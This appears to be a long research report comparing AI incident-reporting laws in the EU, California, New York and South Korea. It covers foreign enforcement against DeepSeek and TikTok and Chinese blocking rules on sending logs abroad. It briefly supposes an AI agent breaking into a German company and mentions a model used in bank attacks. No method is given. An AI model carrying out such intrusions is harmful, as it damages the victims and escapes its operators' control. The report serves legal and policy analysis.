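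California courts generally presume that state laws don't govern conduct entirely outside the state. The state's law on training data expressly refers to systems available to Californians, but SB 53 does not. A developer could argue from this difference that the legislature meant SB 53 for local companies, while the attorney general could argue that lawmakers deliberately left out any geographical limit.

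If the Hangzhou developer's model were above the threshold, the attorney general would have the better argument, because the developer sells API access to a Californian firm. The case would be weaker against a developer that only posts weights on an international website and has no customers in the state.

It is uncertain whether any Chinese developer meets both thresholds. The law counts the revenue of the whole group, so Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance easily exceed $500 million. Compute is harder for outsiders to establish, because they may have to estimate it from a model's size and training data. A start-up without a large parent company may fall below the revenue threshold.

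SB 53 requires smaller frontier developers to publish the basic transparency report and report incidents, but its penalty clause covers only large developers. A Chinese start-up with $400 million in revenue could therefore break the reporting rule without facing a fine under SB 53. Large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue.

California has no register of frontier developers, so the attorney general would first have to work out who the law covers. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page describes an annual review of the law's definitions, which may make this easier. The first review is due by 1 January 2027. The department has to consider whether people other than the developer can check if a model falls under the law.

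### New York's law from January 2027

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is also binding, but it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 and a substantial rewrite on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The rewrite brought New York's law close to California's. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Assembly, 2026) uses the same compute and revenue thresholds and the same four kinds of critical safety incident, and it requires nearly the same transparency report. It is slightly stricter on the safety framework, which must describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic.

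The New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026) gives a frontier developer 72 hours to report an incident, a fifth of the time California allows. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe one has, which makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging an internal investigation. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

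The reports go to an office in the Department of Financial Services, which may forward them to "other governmental entities". That phrase is broader than California's list and might include foreign authorities, although the section doesn't explicitly include them.

New York's law is also clearer about foreign companies. The New York State Senate's *§ 1428. Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model "in whole or in part" in the state before filing a disclosure statement. A Hangzhou company that sells a frontier model to a bank in Manhattan would be deploying it partly in New York, even without an office there.

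The statement must give the company's principal address and any offices in the state. A privately held company must also name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or did so in the past five years. All large developers must name three contacts who can answer official questions. The section doesn't require these contacts to live in New York, so they aren't local representatives in the European sense. They would still give the state someone to call after an incident, which SB 53 doesn't guarantee.

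The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed. If no Chinese developer appears on it, this could mean that none meets the thresholds, that none offers a frontier model in New York, or that one is ignoring the law. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, on top of other penalties.

Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists maximum fines of $1 million for other violations and $3 million for repeat offences. Under the New York State Senate's text of the law, punishable violations include failing to report an incident and breaking one's own safety framework. The law doesn't allow private lawsuits.

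Registration under New York's RAISE Act opened in November 2026, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois passed a similar law in mid-2026 that applies from 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law requires independent audits, which neither California nor New York does. An auditor of a model trained and run in Hangzhou would need access to people and records in China.

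### Federal law and the fight over state laws

The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents, so no AI-specific law requires a Chinese developer to tell the federal government if its model attacks a company in Texas. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) suggests that the laws of California, New York and Illinois could become a de facto national standard without federal legislation.

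California and New York can each designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's own, and a developer can then meet the state's reporting duty by following the federal rule. New York would still require a copy of each report.

The federal government has so far put more effort into opposing state AI rules than into replacing them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes active federal opposition to state regulation of frontier AI. KPMG warns that some state laws may face challenges under Executive Order 14365 or the White House's AI policy framework. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

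In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The 269-page draft, called the Great American AI Act, would also require audits of leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Tech Times names only American companies among those to be audited, and reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

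The dispute over federal attempts to override state AI laws was still going on in late November. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has opposed every such attempt since December 2025. For now, a developer should plan to comply with the state laws.

Restricting Chinese models is a different aim from making their developers more open. Senator Josh Hawley's January 2025 bill proposed banning imports of AI technology from China. Such a ban would cut off the Californian customer's access to the Hangzhou API without giving the customer any information about the model.

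### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, explicitly covers foreign companies whose AI systems may affect users in Korea, according to IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. This rule is much clearer than California's. A chatbot that runs in Hangzhou and has users in Seoul comes under the Act, wherever its developer has offices.

A foreign company without a Korean address must appoint a domestic representative if it passes any one of three thresholds, which the US International Trade Administration lists:

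- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won ($662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the year.

A company may also need a representative if the authorities have fined it for disobeying an order to suspend a service or correct a problem.

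The second threshold is low enough to cover many start-ups that are far too small to count as large developers under California law. Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) says the representative is legally responsible for answering government inquiries and for safety reports. This is useful after an incident, but, as in the EU, the representative may not have access to the logs in China.

Companies have to tell users when a product uses generative AI, and label what it generates. Deepfakes need a clear notice. These duties don't depend on training compute, so they apply to small Chinese models as well as large ones.

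The safety duties are narrower. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that Article 32 covers high-performance AI, while Articles 33 to 35 cover high-impact uses such as healthcare and hiring. A system can fall into both groups. A draft notice from the Ministry of Science and ICT set the compute threshold for high-performance AI at 10^26 FLOP and added risk-based criteria. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes duties to identify, assess and reduce risks, manage incidents and submit the results to the authorities.

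Submitting the results of safety work is different from reporting each incident when it happens. A ministry that receives a description of a company's emergency procedures may still learn about a particular break-in from the victim. Article 32 applies to the main DeepSeek model in the attacks on South Korean banks only if that model meets the criteria for high-performance AI.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $21,000. Cooley lists three grounds for it: failing to notify users about AI, failing to appoint a representative, and disobeying a corrective order or refusing an inspection. Breaching the safety duties isn't on the list, so the ministry could apparently fine a company for that only after it disobeyed a corrective order. For a company that barely passes the AI revenue threshold, the maximum fine is about 0.3% of its AI revenue. The ministry can also suspend a dangerous service,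 which is a much stronger threat than the fine.

Even these fines are mostly on hold. The ministry promised a grace period of at least a year when it published its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* in November 2025. The International Trade Administration says that the ministry is deferring both investigations and fines during 2026 in all but exceptional cases. The duties still apply, so a company that waits for the first fines before appointing a representative is breaking the law.

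### The Hangzhou model under four laws

At 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the Hangzhou model is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but reaches only half of California's.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | First incident report | Recipient | Local representative | Does it apply to the Hangzhou model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Test the model and reduce systemic risks | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes | Yes |
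| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Transparency report; safety framework for large developers | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life or of serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; another suitable authority for the 24-hour report | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California, plus registration for large developers | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life or of serious injury | Office in the Department of Financial Services; another suitable authority for the 24-hour report | No, but large developers name three contacts | No |
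| South Korea, AI Basic Act | None for labelling; 10^26 FLOP and risk criteria in the draft safety notice | Labelling; safety measures for high-performance AI | No set deadline for individual incidents in the Act | Ministry of Science and ICT | Yes, above the revenue or user thresholds | Only the labelling rules, and only if it has users in Korea |

If Incident B does serious damage, the developer has to report it to the EU authorities but not to California's, although it sells the same model to customers in both places. SB 53 also gives the Californian customer no right to a transparency report or a safety framework.

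Further training could change that. If the developer used another 6 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning to make the model a better agent, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26, above the thresholds in California and New York. With $300 million in revenue, California would require the developer to provide a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but the developer would face no fine under SB 53 for ignoring either duty. With $600 million, it would also need a safety framework and have to publish summaries of its risk assessments, and it could be fined up to $1 million per violation.

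The Californian customer would then know more about the model before an incident, but the developer would probably still not have to tell either state about the break-in at the German company.

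## What have foreign regulators managed to enforce?

Foreign regulators have persuaded Chinese companies to rewrite privacy policies, stop some data transfers and temporarily halt downloads of an app. No regulator has publicly confirmed receiving an AI incident report from a developer based in China. The main cases rest on privacy or consumer law because the AI laws in Europe, South Korea and the American states are too new to have led to a case against a Chinese developer.

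### Italy's order against DeepSeek

On 30 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek's chatbot to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. Romano's *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation* cites Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR as the legal basis, which lets an authority limit or ban the processing of personal data.

The Garante had asked two days earlier what data the chatbot collected and whether the companies stored it in China. They replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them, according to the Garante's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025). The Garante found the reply "entirely unsatisfactory", issued the order the same day and opened an investigation.

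D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing* describes the order as definitive, which suggests it has no end date. But the Garante can't switch off a server in Hangzhou. The most visible change came the day before the order, when DeepSeek became unavailable in Apple's and Google's Italian app stores.

Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, later obtained more from DeepSeek under consumer law. In June 2025 it opened a case about whether DeepSeek properly warned users that its answers could be false. It closed the case around the turn of the year, after the companies made binding commitments to give clearer warnings. The disclosure was modest, since most chatbots carry a similar warning, but it came from companies that had denied being subject to European law.

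### South Korea's suspension of new downloads

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) obtained more from DeepSeek by leaving it the option of resuming new downloads of its app. DeepSeek launched the app there in January 2025, and new downloads stopped in February after the company acknowledged that it had overlooked some of the country's privacy rules.

Accounts differ on who stopped DeepSeek downloads in South Korea. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S Korea data protection authority finds DeepSeek breached data privacy rules* says the regulator suspended them, while IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* says DeepSeek withdrew voluntarily. CADE Project's *Privacy violations* says both, which is plausible if the company agreed to a step the regulator wanted.

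In April the PIPC found that the app had sent data to at least three companies in China and one in the United States without proper consent. One recipient, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had also received the text of users' prompts. DeepSeek said the transfers helped it improve the service and its security. The PIPC saw no need to send entire prompts, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). DeepSeek said it had blocked these transfers from 10 April, two weeks before the PIPC announced its findings (The Express Tribune, 2025).

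The regulator also found ordinary compliance failures. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reports that DeepSeek claimed not to collect data from children under 14 but had no age check. Its privacy policy was available only in Chinese and English and didn't explain how the company deleted data.

The PIPC recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had sent to Volcano Engine, establish a legal basis for transfers abroad, appoint a representative in South Korea and improve its security. A recommendation that a company accepts within ten days has the same force as a correction order, and the company must report what it has done.

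On 28 April, DeepSeek published a privacy policy in Korean, and downloads resumed. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that the company had accepted the recommendations only in part.

DeepSeek gave the PIPC documents on its overseas data transfers during the investigation, which is the clearest case of a developer in China giving a foreign regulator internal information. It had good reason to cooperate because it wanted to get back into the app stores. But the PIPC can't easily check whether Volcano Engine has deleted the prompts from servers in China, so it depends largely on what the companies tell it.

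The PIPC can also act against a local company that sends data to China. IAPP describes a case against the South Korean payment company Kakao Pay, in which the regulator declared a transfer to China illegal and used the breach to justify the deletion of a model. The PIPC has also fined Chinese companies. In July 2024 it fined the shopping site AliExpress 1.97 billion won for passing customers' details to sellers in other countries without telling the customers, and ordered it to rewrite its privacy policy.

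### Berlin's notice to Apple and Google

On 6 May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner told DeepSeek to stop transferring users' data to China, meet the GDPR's conditions for the transfers, or remove its app from German app stores. DeepSeek did none of these. Matussek reports in *Apple, Google warned by Germany that DeepSeek is illegal* that the commissioner chose not to fine the company because a fine couldn't be enforced in China.

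On 27 June, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Article 16 lets anyone report illegal content to the company that hosts it. The commissioner argued that DeepSeek was breaking Article 46(1) of the GDPR because it hadn't shown that German users' data was protected in China to a level equivalent to the EU's.

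A platform that receives a notice under Article 16 must consider the complaint but need not agree with it. If it ignores the notice, it can become liable for the content, but only if a careful company could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal analysis. This standard is hard to meet in a dispute about surveillance powers in China, and harder still because Christakis doubts whether the GDPR's transfer rules cover data that an app collects directly from its users.

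The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's *Jahresbericht 2025* records that Apple and Google refused to block the app. At the end of 2025, the commissioner planned to use the platforms' internal complaints procedures. If they failed, the commissioner could turn to an out-of-court dispute settlement body, which can't impose a binding decision.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* questions whether Apple and Google should decide complex data protection disputes. It also warns that a non-binding notice could make an app "illegal" in one EU country while it remains acceptable in another. These are good objections to relying on notices alone, although waiting for a court ruling could leave an unlawful service running for years.

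### TikTok and the value of a European office

TikTok is a video app, but its case raises the same question of whether people in China can access Europeans' data. The important difference is that TikTok has a company in Ireland, which the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) can question, inspect and fine.

In May 2025 the Irish Data Protection Commission (2025) fined TikTok €530 million, of which €485 million was for unlawfully transferring user data to China and €45 million for failing to tell users about the transfers. TikTok stored the data in Singapore and the United States, but staff in China could open it remotely, which the GDPR treats as a transfer. The regulator also ordered TikTok to bring its processing into line with the GDPR within six months or suspend the transfers.

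TikTok said throughout the inquiry that it didn't store European data on servers in China. In April 2025 it told the DPC that this was wrong. It said it had discovered in February that a limited amount was stored there, and had since deleted it. The DPC opened a second inquiry in July, which included an inspection at TikTok's offices, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026). A European office gave the regulator a place to inspect but didn't ensure that the company's first answers were accurate.

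TikTok appealed, and the courts have let the transfers continue. The High Court suspended the ban in November 2025 because it considered the risk to users limited and temporary, and the damage to TikTok almost impossible to quantify. The Supreme Court agreed, RTÉ reported.

In June 2026 Ireland's High Court upheld the DPC's findings that TikTok had broken the law, but told the regulator to reconsider its corrective orders. According to Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026), the DPC had wrongly refused to consider an expert opinion on Chinese law and hadn't explained why TikTok's new privacy measures made no difference. The Next Web's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban* reports that TikTok could keep transferring data in the meantime.

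The size of the fine was also unsettled, because the High Court confirmed that the DPC could impose one but left the amount for later. Newman (2026), in *TikTok to see more clarity on GDPR fine calculation from EU court*, reported in July that the EU's highest court would give guidance on the rules for calculating GDPR fines.

The June judgment should nevertheless help regulators in future cases. A company that sends data to China must show that the data is properly protected there, and a regulator can find a breach by identifying a gap in the company's assessment, without carrying out an independent study of Chinese law. The same reasoning could apply to an AI developer whose engineers in Hangzhou open chat logs stored in Frankfurt.

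British regulators have also had to wait for payment. The UK's Information Commissioner fined TikTok £12.7 million over children's data in 2023, but TikTok did not drop its appeal and agree to pay until September 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok drops appeal, agrees to pay £12.7m child data fine* (2026).

Regulators can sometimes also get information from a company with a local presence before it launches a product. McCann FitzGerald reports that the DPC reviewed OpenAI's data protection assessment for its ChatGPT Agent, requested a technical demonstration and secured clearer information for users before the EU launch in July 2025.

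### Working through app stores, hosts and customers

When a developer is out of reach, a regulator can turn to the companies that distribute, host or use the developer's model. The effect depends on how people access the model.

| Where the authority acts | What it can stop | Effect on use through an API | Effect on downloaded weights | Information it may obtain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App store | New installations | None | None | Little beyond download figures |
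| Cloud host | Service from that host's servers | Only that host's API | None on copies elsewhere | The host's logs |
| Model-sharing site | New downloads from that site | None | None on existing copies | Some download and account records |
| Government devices and contracts | Use by officials and contractors | Can ban it for them | Can ban them too, if the rule covers local copies | Suppliers' statements about the models they use |
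| Sensitive data transfers | Certain transfers to China | Limits what customers can send | None, if the data stays on local servers | Customers' records and audits |
| Technology supply chain | Sales, use or updates of a product | Can ban it | Hard to enforce on existing copies | Documents collected during a review |
| The business that deploys the model | That business's use | Covers it | Covers them | Its logs and its own incident reports |

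An app-store ban can therefore protect people who would otherwise have installed a chatbot, but it does little about Incident B, in which an AI agent breaks into a German company. The attacker doesn't need the app and may be outside Germany, and the developer's API keeps running.

A cloud host in Germany is a more useful source of evidence, and the German authorities could stop it from running its copy of the model while they investigated. But the host might know very little about how the developer trained the model, and its logs wouldn't cover other copies.

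Completely removing a model from a sharing site such as Hugging Face could leave people who still use existing copies with no easy way to find out about a fix, because the site may be where the developer publishes repaired versions and safety warnings.

### Government bans and US restrictions

Governments can ban a product from their own systems much more easily than from a whole country. In February 2025 Australia directed federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from government systems and devices. Texas had already banned the app on state devices. These rules bind officials, so they don't depend on DeepSeek's cooperation.

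A government can also use procurement rules to make contractors disclose which models they use, to ban some models from the contract and to ask for incident reports. A ban on Chinese apps might not cover Chinese model weights inside an American company's software.

The US Justice Department's Data Security Program, in force since April 2025, restricts dealings that would give companies from China and certain other countries access to large amounts of sensitive American data. It applies to the American company that sends the data. If the Californian customer wanted to send the health records of 50,000 Americans to the Hangzhou API, it would exceed the 10,000-person threshold for health data and would need security measures that keep the developer from seeing identifiable records. Using an American host would probably be easier. The rule also requires records and audits, but these show how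 the customer protected the data, not whether the model helped someone break into a network.

A 2019 executive order gives the US Commerce Department a broader power over information technology from foreign adversaries. In 2024 the department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States and, after a transition period, from updating it. A similar ban on a Chinese model could stop sales of API access. It could also stop security updates, a problem for customers who hadn't yet replaced the model.

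Chinese companies can challenge some American restrictions in court. Yicai Global reports that the Pentagon added the pharmaceutical services company WuXi AppTec to its list of "Chinese military companies" in June 2026. In August a judge temporarily blocked the listing, finding it likely to be "arbitrary and capricious". The case doesn't concern AI, but it shows that a government may have to defend its evidence even when it invokes national security.

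### The House chairs' report

A 20 November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees recommends barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. It also calls for more investment in American open models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes the chairs' concern that American companies are becoming dependent on models that would take years to remove.

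There is a reasonable security case for this, because moving a model to American servers doesn't fix weaknesses in its weights. Even without proof of a backdoor, a power company may have good reason to avoid a model if it can't question the developer after an incident.

One objection to banning models by origin is that origin is a crude measure of risk. A ban would exclude a well-tested Chinese model running on an isolated American server while allowing a poorly tested model from elsewhere. DoorDash's estimate of six months to replace one model suggests that companies would need a long transition, and a rushed replacement could introduce new faults. A ban would also be hard to enforce because a supplier can hide a model's origin.

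The proposals also don't require anyone to report incidents. Congress could instead, or in addition, require contractors to name the models they use, keep logs and report serious failures to an American authority. The answers Airbnb and DoorDash gave congressional investigators about their use of Chinese models suggest this could work.

### Making the foreign customer responsible

The Berlin firm is much easier to regulate than its supplier. A German authority can inspect it, fine it and order it to stop using the API. If personal data leaks, the firm has to report the leak itself under the GDPR, even if the developer doesn't answer questions from abroad.

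The Berlin firm's knowledge is limited, however, because the developer holds the API logs. In Incident B, the attacker may have used another customer's account, in which case requiring the Berlin firm to report incidents would produce no report about the break-in.

The firm can reduce this problem with a contract that requires prompt notice of incidents, access to relevant logs, a minimum period for keeping them and notice before the model changes. It should also ask for proof of compliance from the start. Gu Zhaoqin, the Chinese lawyer whose talk Yicai Global covered, said that once a dispute begins, many Chinese companies can't produce documents showing they had followed the rules at the time. Gu considers small and mid-sized private companies the most exposed.

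A large customer may be able to negotiate these terms, but a small one usually has to accept the developer's standard contract. If it downloads free weights under an open licence, it has no supplier to negotiate with.

### Do bans make companies less willing to cooperate?

Supporters of bans can argue that a ban stops a harmful data flow without the developer's cooperation, because chats that never reach a server in China can't leak from it. The Berlin commissioner also argued that Chinese authorities have extensive rights to obtain data from Chinese companies and that German users lack effective legal remedies in China. These risks may be reason enough for a ministry or an electricity network to exclude a service before an incident occurs.

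Critics argue that a company with no business left to lose in a market has little reason to respond to regulators there. The South Korean and Italian cases give this argument some support. South Korea blocked new downloads until DeepSeek made changes, and DeepSeek supplied documents and revised its policy within about ten weeks. Italy imposed a definitive order within days, after DeepSeek denied that European law applied.

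But DeepSeek had refused to engage properly before Italy issued its order, so the order can't have caused that refusal. DeepSeek also continued to deal with Italy's competition authority afterwards. A company that loses part of a market may still be interested in the rest, particularly if it wants customers elsewhere in the EU.

*The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Sun, 2026) argues that American restrictions on chip exports make Chinese companies more dependent on subsidised domestic computing, and so more likely to follow Beijing's priorities. This mechanism doesn't apply directly to app bans, which don't affect a company's access to chips. But losing foreign revenue could still make the Chinese government and domestic customers more important to a developer than foreign regulators.

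A temporary suspension with clear conditions for return is therefore the better choice when a regulator wants information or changes to a service. Permanent exclusion makes more sense for sensitive government systems, where officials may not accept the risk even if the company cooperates.

### Has any developer in China reported an AI incident abroad?

There is no publicly confirmed case of a company reporting a failure of its China-hosted AI model to a foreign regulator. The documents DeepSeek gave South Korea's privacy regulator, the PIPC, explained its data transfers, and its commitments in Italy concerned warnings about false answers. TikTok's correction in Ireland came closest, but it concerned where data was stored. TikTok also has an Irish subsidiary, and it made the correction about two months after discovering the error.

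Developers could still have reported incidents without the public knowing, because authorities often keep such reports confidential. The regulators in these cases were asking about privacy and consumer protection, so the developers weren't refusing requests for AI incident reports. Whether Chinese law would have let them answer such a request is a separate question.

The attacks on South Korean banks would have been an obvious occasion for a report, but it was CrowdStrike that publicly identified DeepSeek's model.

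## May a Chinese company report an incident to a foreign authority?

A Chinese company can probably tell a foreign authority that an incident happened, but it should get the Chinese government's approval before handing over the logs that show how it happened. Chinese law contains blocking provisions, which forbid companies to give data to a foreign authority without that approval. The main provisions don't mention AI incidents. Lawmakers wrote them with foreign courts and investigators in mind, so applying them to a short safety notice takes some interpretation.

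### The approval rule for data stored in China

The most important provision is Article 36 of the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021. In the official English text, the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), the article requires Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests for data under treaties or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. It also prohibits organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to an "overseas judicial or law enforcement body" without approval. Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021) notes that this prohibition covers multinational companies with operations in China.

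A company that breaks the rule faces a warning and a possible fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan. If the consequences are serious, the fine is 1 million to 5 million yuan, and the authorities can also suspend the business or revoke its licence. The staff responsible face fines of up to 500,000 yuan each. When lawmakers added the penalties, Borak reported in the South China Morning Post that the penalties also shield companies from foreign pressure, because a company can point to the fine when it refuses a demand.

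Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law contains the same rule for personal information. The maximum fine under that law is much higher.

### Is an AI regulator a "law-enforcement body"?

A foreign regulator probably counts as a "law enforcement" body under China's Data Security Law if it can investigate and punish companies. The Chinese term, 执法机构, is broader than the English phrase, which suggests the police, because Chinese officials also use 执法 for inspections and fines by regulators such as the CAC. Clifford Chance's *PRC Data Security Law* (2021) translates the term as "enforcement authorities", which describes the EU's AI Office well.

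California's Office of Emergency Services is a closer case because it collects incident reports but leaves lawsuits to the attorney general. A developer would be unwise to rely on this distinction, since the office can pass the reports to other state agencies.

DeepSeek gave South Korea's privacy regulator documents about its data transfers in 2025, so Chinese law evidently allows some cooperation. It isn't publicly known whether DeepSeek asked for approval.

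### Does it matter whether anyone asked for the data?

The safer reading of Article 36 is that it covers data a company volunteers as well as answers to foreign demands, because the ban itself is not limited to such answers. Zhou, Li and Chen (2021), writing for the Chinese firm Global Law Office, describe it simply as a prohibition on providing data without approval. A developer could still argue that it covers only answers to foreign demands, because the article begins with requests. A report under the EU AI Act falls between volunteering data and answering a demand, since the law requires the report but no official has asked for particular records.

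The difference still matters because the developer decides what goes into a notice and can describe the incident without including the logs. Even that notice might fall under the ban, because the Data Security Law defines data as any record of information, and an engineer's summary of the logs is also a record. Applying the ban to a sentence saying that someone used a model in an attack on Monday would be a strained reading, but the law sets no minimum amount of data.

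### What if the data is on a server abroad?

Article 36 covers only data stored in China. If the developer's only logs are in Frankfurt, it can give them to the AI Office without approval under that article, even though its headquarters is in Hangzhou. If it keeps copies in both China and Frankfurt, it has a good argument that it can hand over the Frankfurt copy without approval. Moving the logs to Frankfurt after the incident to avoid needing approval would look like evasion.

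For a service from China, the logs are normally in China, so Article 36 applies even when the customer is in Berlin.

### What approval involves

Gibson Dunn (2021) noted that the law doesn't identify the "competent authority" that gives approval. Article 36 also has no application form, deadline or emergency exception. Jones Day expected the government to issue more detailed guidance. In September 2026 the vice-minister of justice, Wu Yanjun, said the ministry would coordinate legislative work on judicial assistance in civil and commercial matters, according to Xinhua's *China to bolster opening up with better legal framework for foreign-related affairs* (2026). That work may help with foreign lawsuits, but reporting an incident to an AI regulator is not a lawsuit.

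The developer would probably first ask the CAC's provincial office, where it also reports its own network failures. It couldn't count on an answer within the five days that the EU's voluntary Code of Practice allows for reporting a serious cyberattack.

### Software flaws, important data and state secrets

The 2021 vulnerability rules, which also require reports to MIIT, restrict what people in China can tell foreigners about unpublished flaws. ITPro's *China tightens the reins on cyber security* explains that no one may give such information to "overseas organizations or individuals" other than the product's manufacturer. According to the Chinese law firm Han Kun, the rules apply to hardware and software makers, network operators, and people who find, collect or publish flaws.

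The ban appears in the article on publishing flaws, so a developer could argue that the ban doesn't stop it from describing a flaw in its own product. The rules even require makers to warn affected users and explain the fix. The argument is weaker for a flaw in someone else's product. If the agent in Incident B entered the German company through an unknown flaw in a firewall, the developer could tell the firewall's maker, which could then tell the German authorities. Linklaters' *US China Tech between an IT rock and a hard place* says the rules don't seem to apply to companies registered abroad.

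A separate rule restricts exports of "important data", whoever receives it. In serious cases, a company that breaks this rule faces a fine of up to 10 million yuan. Under China's March 2024 rules on cross-border data flows, a company needn't apply for an export assessment on this ground unless the authorities have told it, or announced publicly, that its data is important. Ordinary API logs from foreign customers are therefore unlikely to count as important data, though a record of weaknesses in a Chinese power network could.

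The Data Security Law leaves state secrets to a separate, stricter law. A developer that also serves Chinese ministries or defence firms would have to make sure a log extract contained nothing from those customers.

### The 2026 regulation against foreign jurisdiction

In April 2026, China's State Council issued Decree 835, a binding regulation against "improper extraterritorial jurisdiction". *Regulations on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026), Xinhua's bilingual text, lists what the authorities must consider, including whether the foreign measure violates international law, whether the conduct has an appropriate connection with the foreign state, and whether the measure harms China or its companies. The Ministry of Justice can publicly announce that it has found a measure improper. Nobody may then carry out the measure or help to do so, but Chinese companies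 can apply for an exemption.

Penalties for defying an order under the decree include fines and restrictions on sending data abroad, according to Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*. Chinese companies can also sue anyone who harms them by complying with the foreign measure.

The ministry first used the decree on 15 May 2026, during the European Commission's investigation into whether foreign subsidies had helped Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. The Commission had asked Nuctech's European subsidiaries for employees' emails, which were on the parent company's servers in China. Cleary Gottlieb's *China Designates EC FSR Measures during EC Investigation of Nuctech as “Unjustified”* (2026) reports that the ministry objected to demands for "extensive and unnecessary" information located in China. In August the ministry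 issued a similar notice about the EU's investigation of the retailer JD.com (Xinhua, *China says EU's probe into e-commerce giant JD.com unlawful*, 2026).

Both notices concern broad demands under the EU's foreign subsidy rules, not the AI Act, so they are weak evidence that China would block a one-page incident report. They are more relevant to the Commission's power to request a model's weights and source code, because such a request is much closer to what the ministry objected to in May.

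The decree's relationship with the older laws is not entirely clear. According to a translation by CISTEC, a Japanese research centre on trade controls, Article 19 of the decree leaves data security and judicial assistance to their own laws where those laws have specific provisions. Yet the ministry used the decree against a demand for stored emails, which Article 36 already seemed to cover.

The Ministry of Commerce's 2021 blocking rules are less relevant. They apply when a foreign law stops Chinese companies from doing normal business with a third country, and a requirement to report incidents doesn't do that.

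### Protecting sovereignty, or protecting companies from questions?

The Chinese government presents these rules as a defence of its sovereignty. On 30 November 2026 the US government warned American companies about several of China's new laws. The Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the laws were "defensive in nature" and didn't target any country, and that law-abiding companies had nothing to worry about (Xinhua's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China* (2026)).

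China is right that other governments have blocking rules too. A French law of 1968, tightened in 1980, restricts giving commercial and technical information to foreign authorities for use as evidence. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign order for personal data is generally enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, although a company may have other legal grounds for transferring the data.

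Critics object more to the breadth of the Chinese rules than to their existence. SCMP's *How China is reinforcing its legal shield against foreign pressure* reports that the European Chamber of Commerce in China said Decree 835 went far beyond similar Western laws because of its vague language and the discretion it gives officials. CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026), by contrast, describes the decree as restrained. For incident reports, the critics have the better argument, because a company with five days to report needs to know in advance what it may send, and wide discretion makes that harder even if officials use it sparingly.

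### A notice to the AI Office about Incident B

Suppose the Hangzhou developer wants to notify the AI Office about the AI agent's break-in, and its logs are in China.

| Information | Approval needed in China? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the break-in and name of the model | Probably not | A bare fact that the developer could also publish |
| Type of failure and harm to the victim | Probably not | The victim can supply most of it |
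| Remedy, such as a closed account or a new filter | Probably not | A general description needs no stored records |
| Prompts, answers and API logs | Yes, on the safer reading | Data Security Law, Article 36 |
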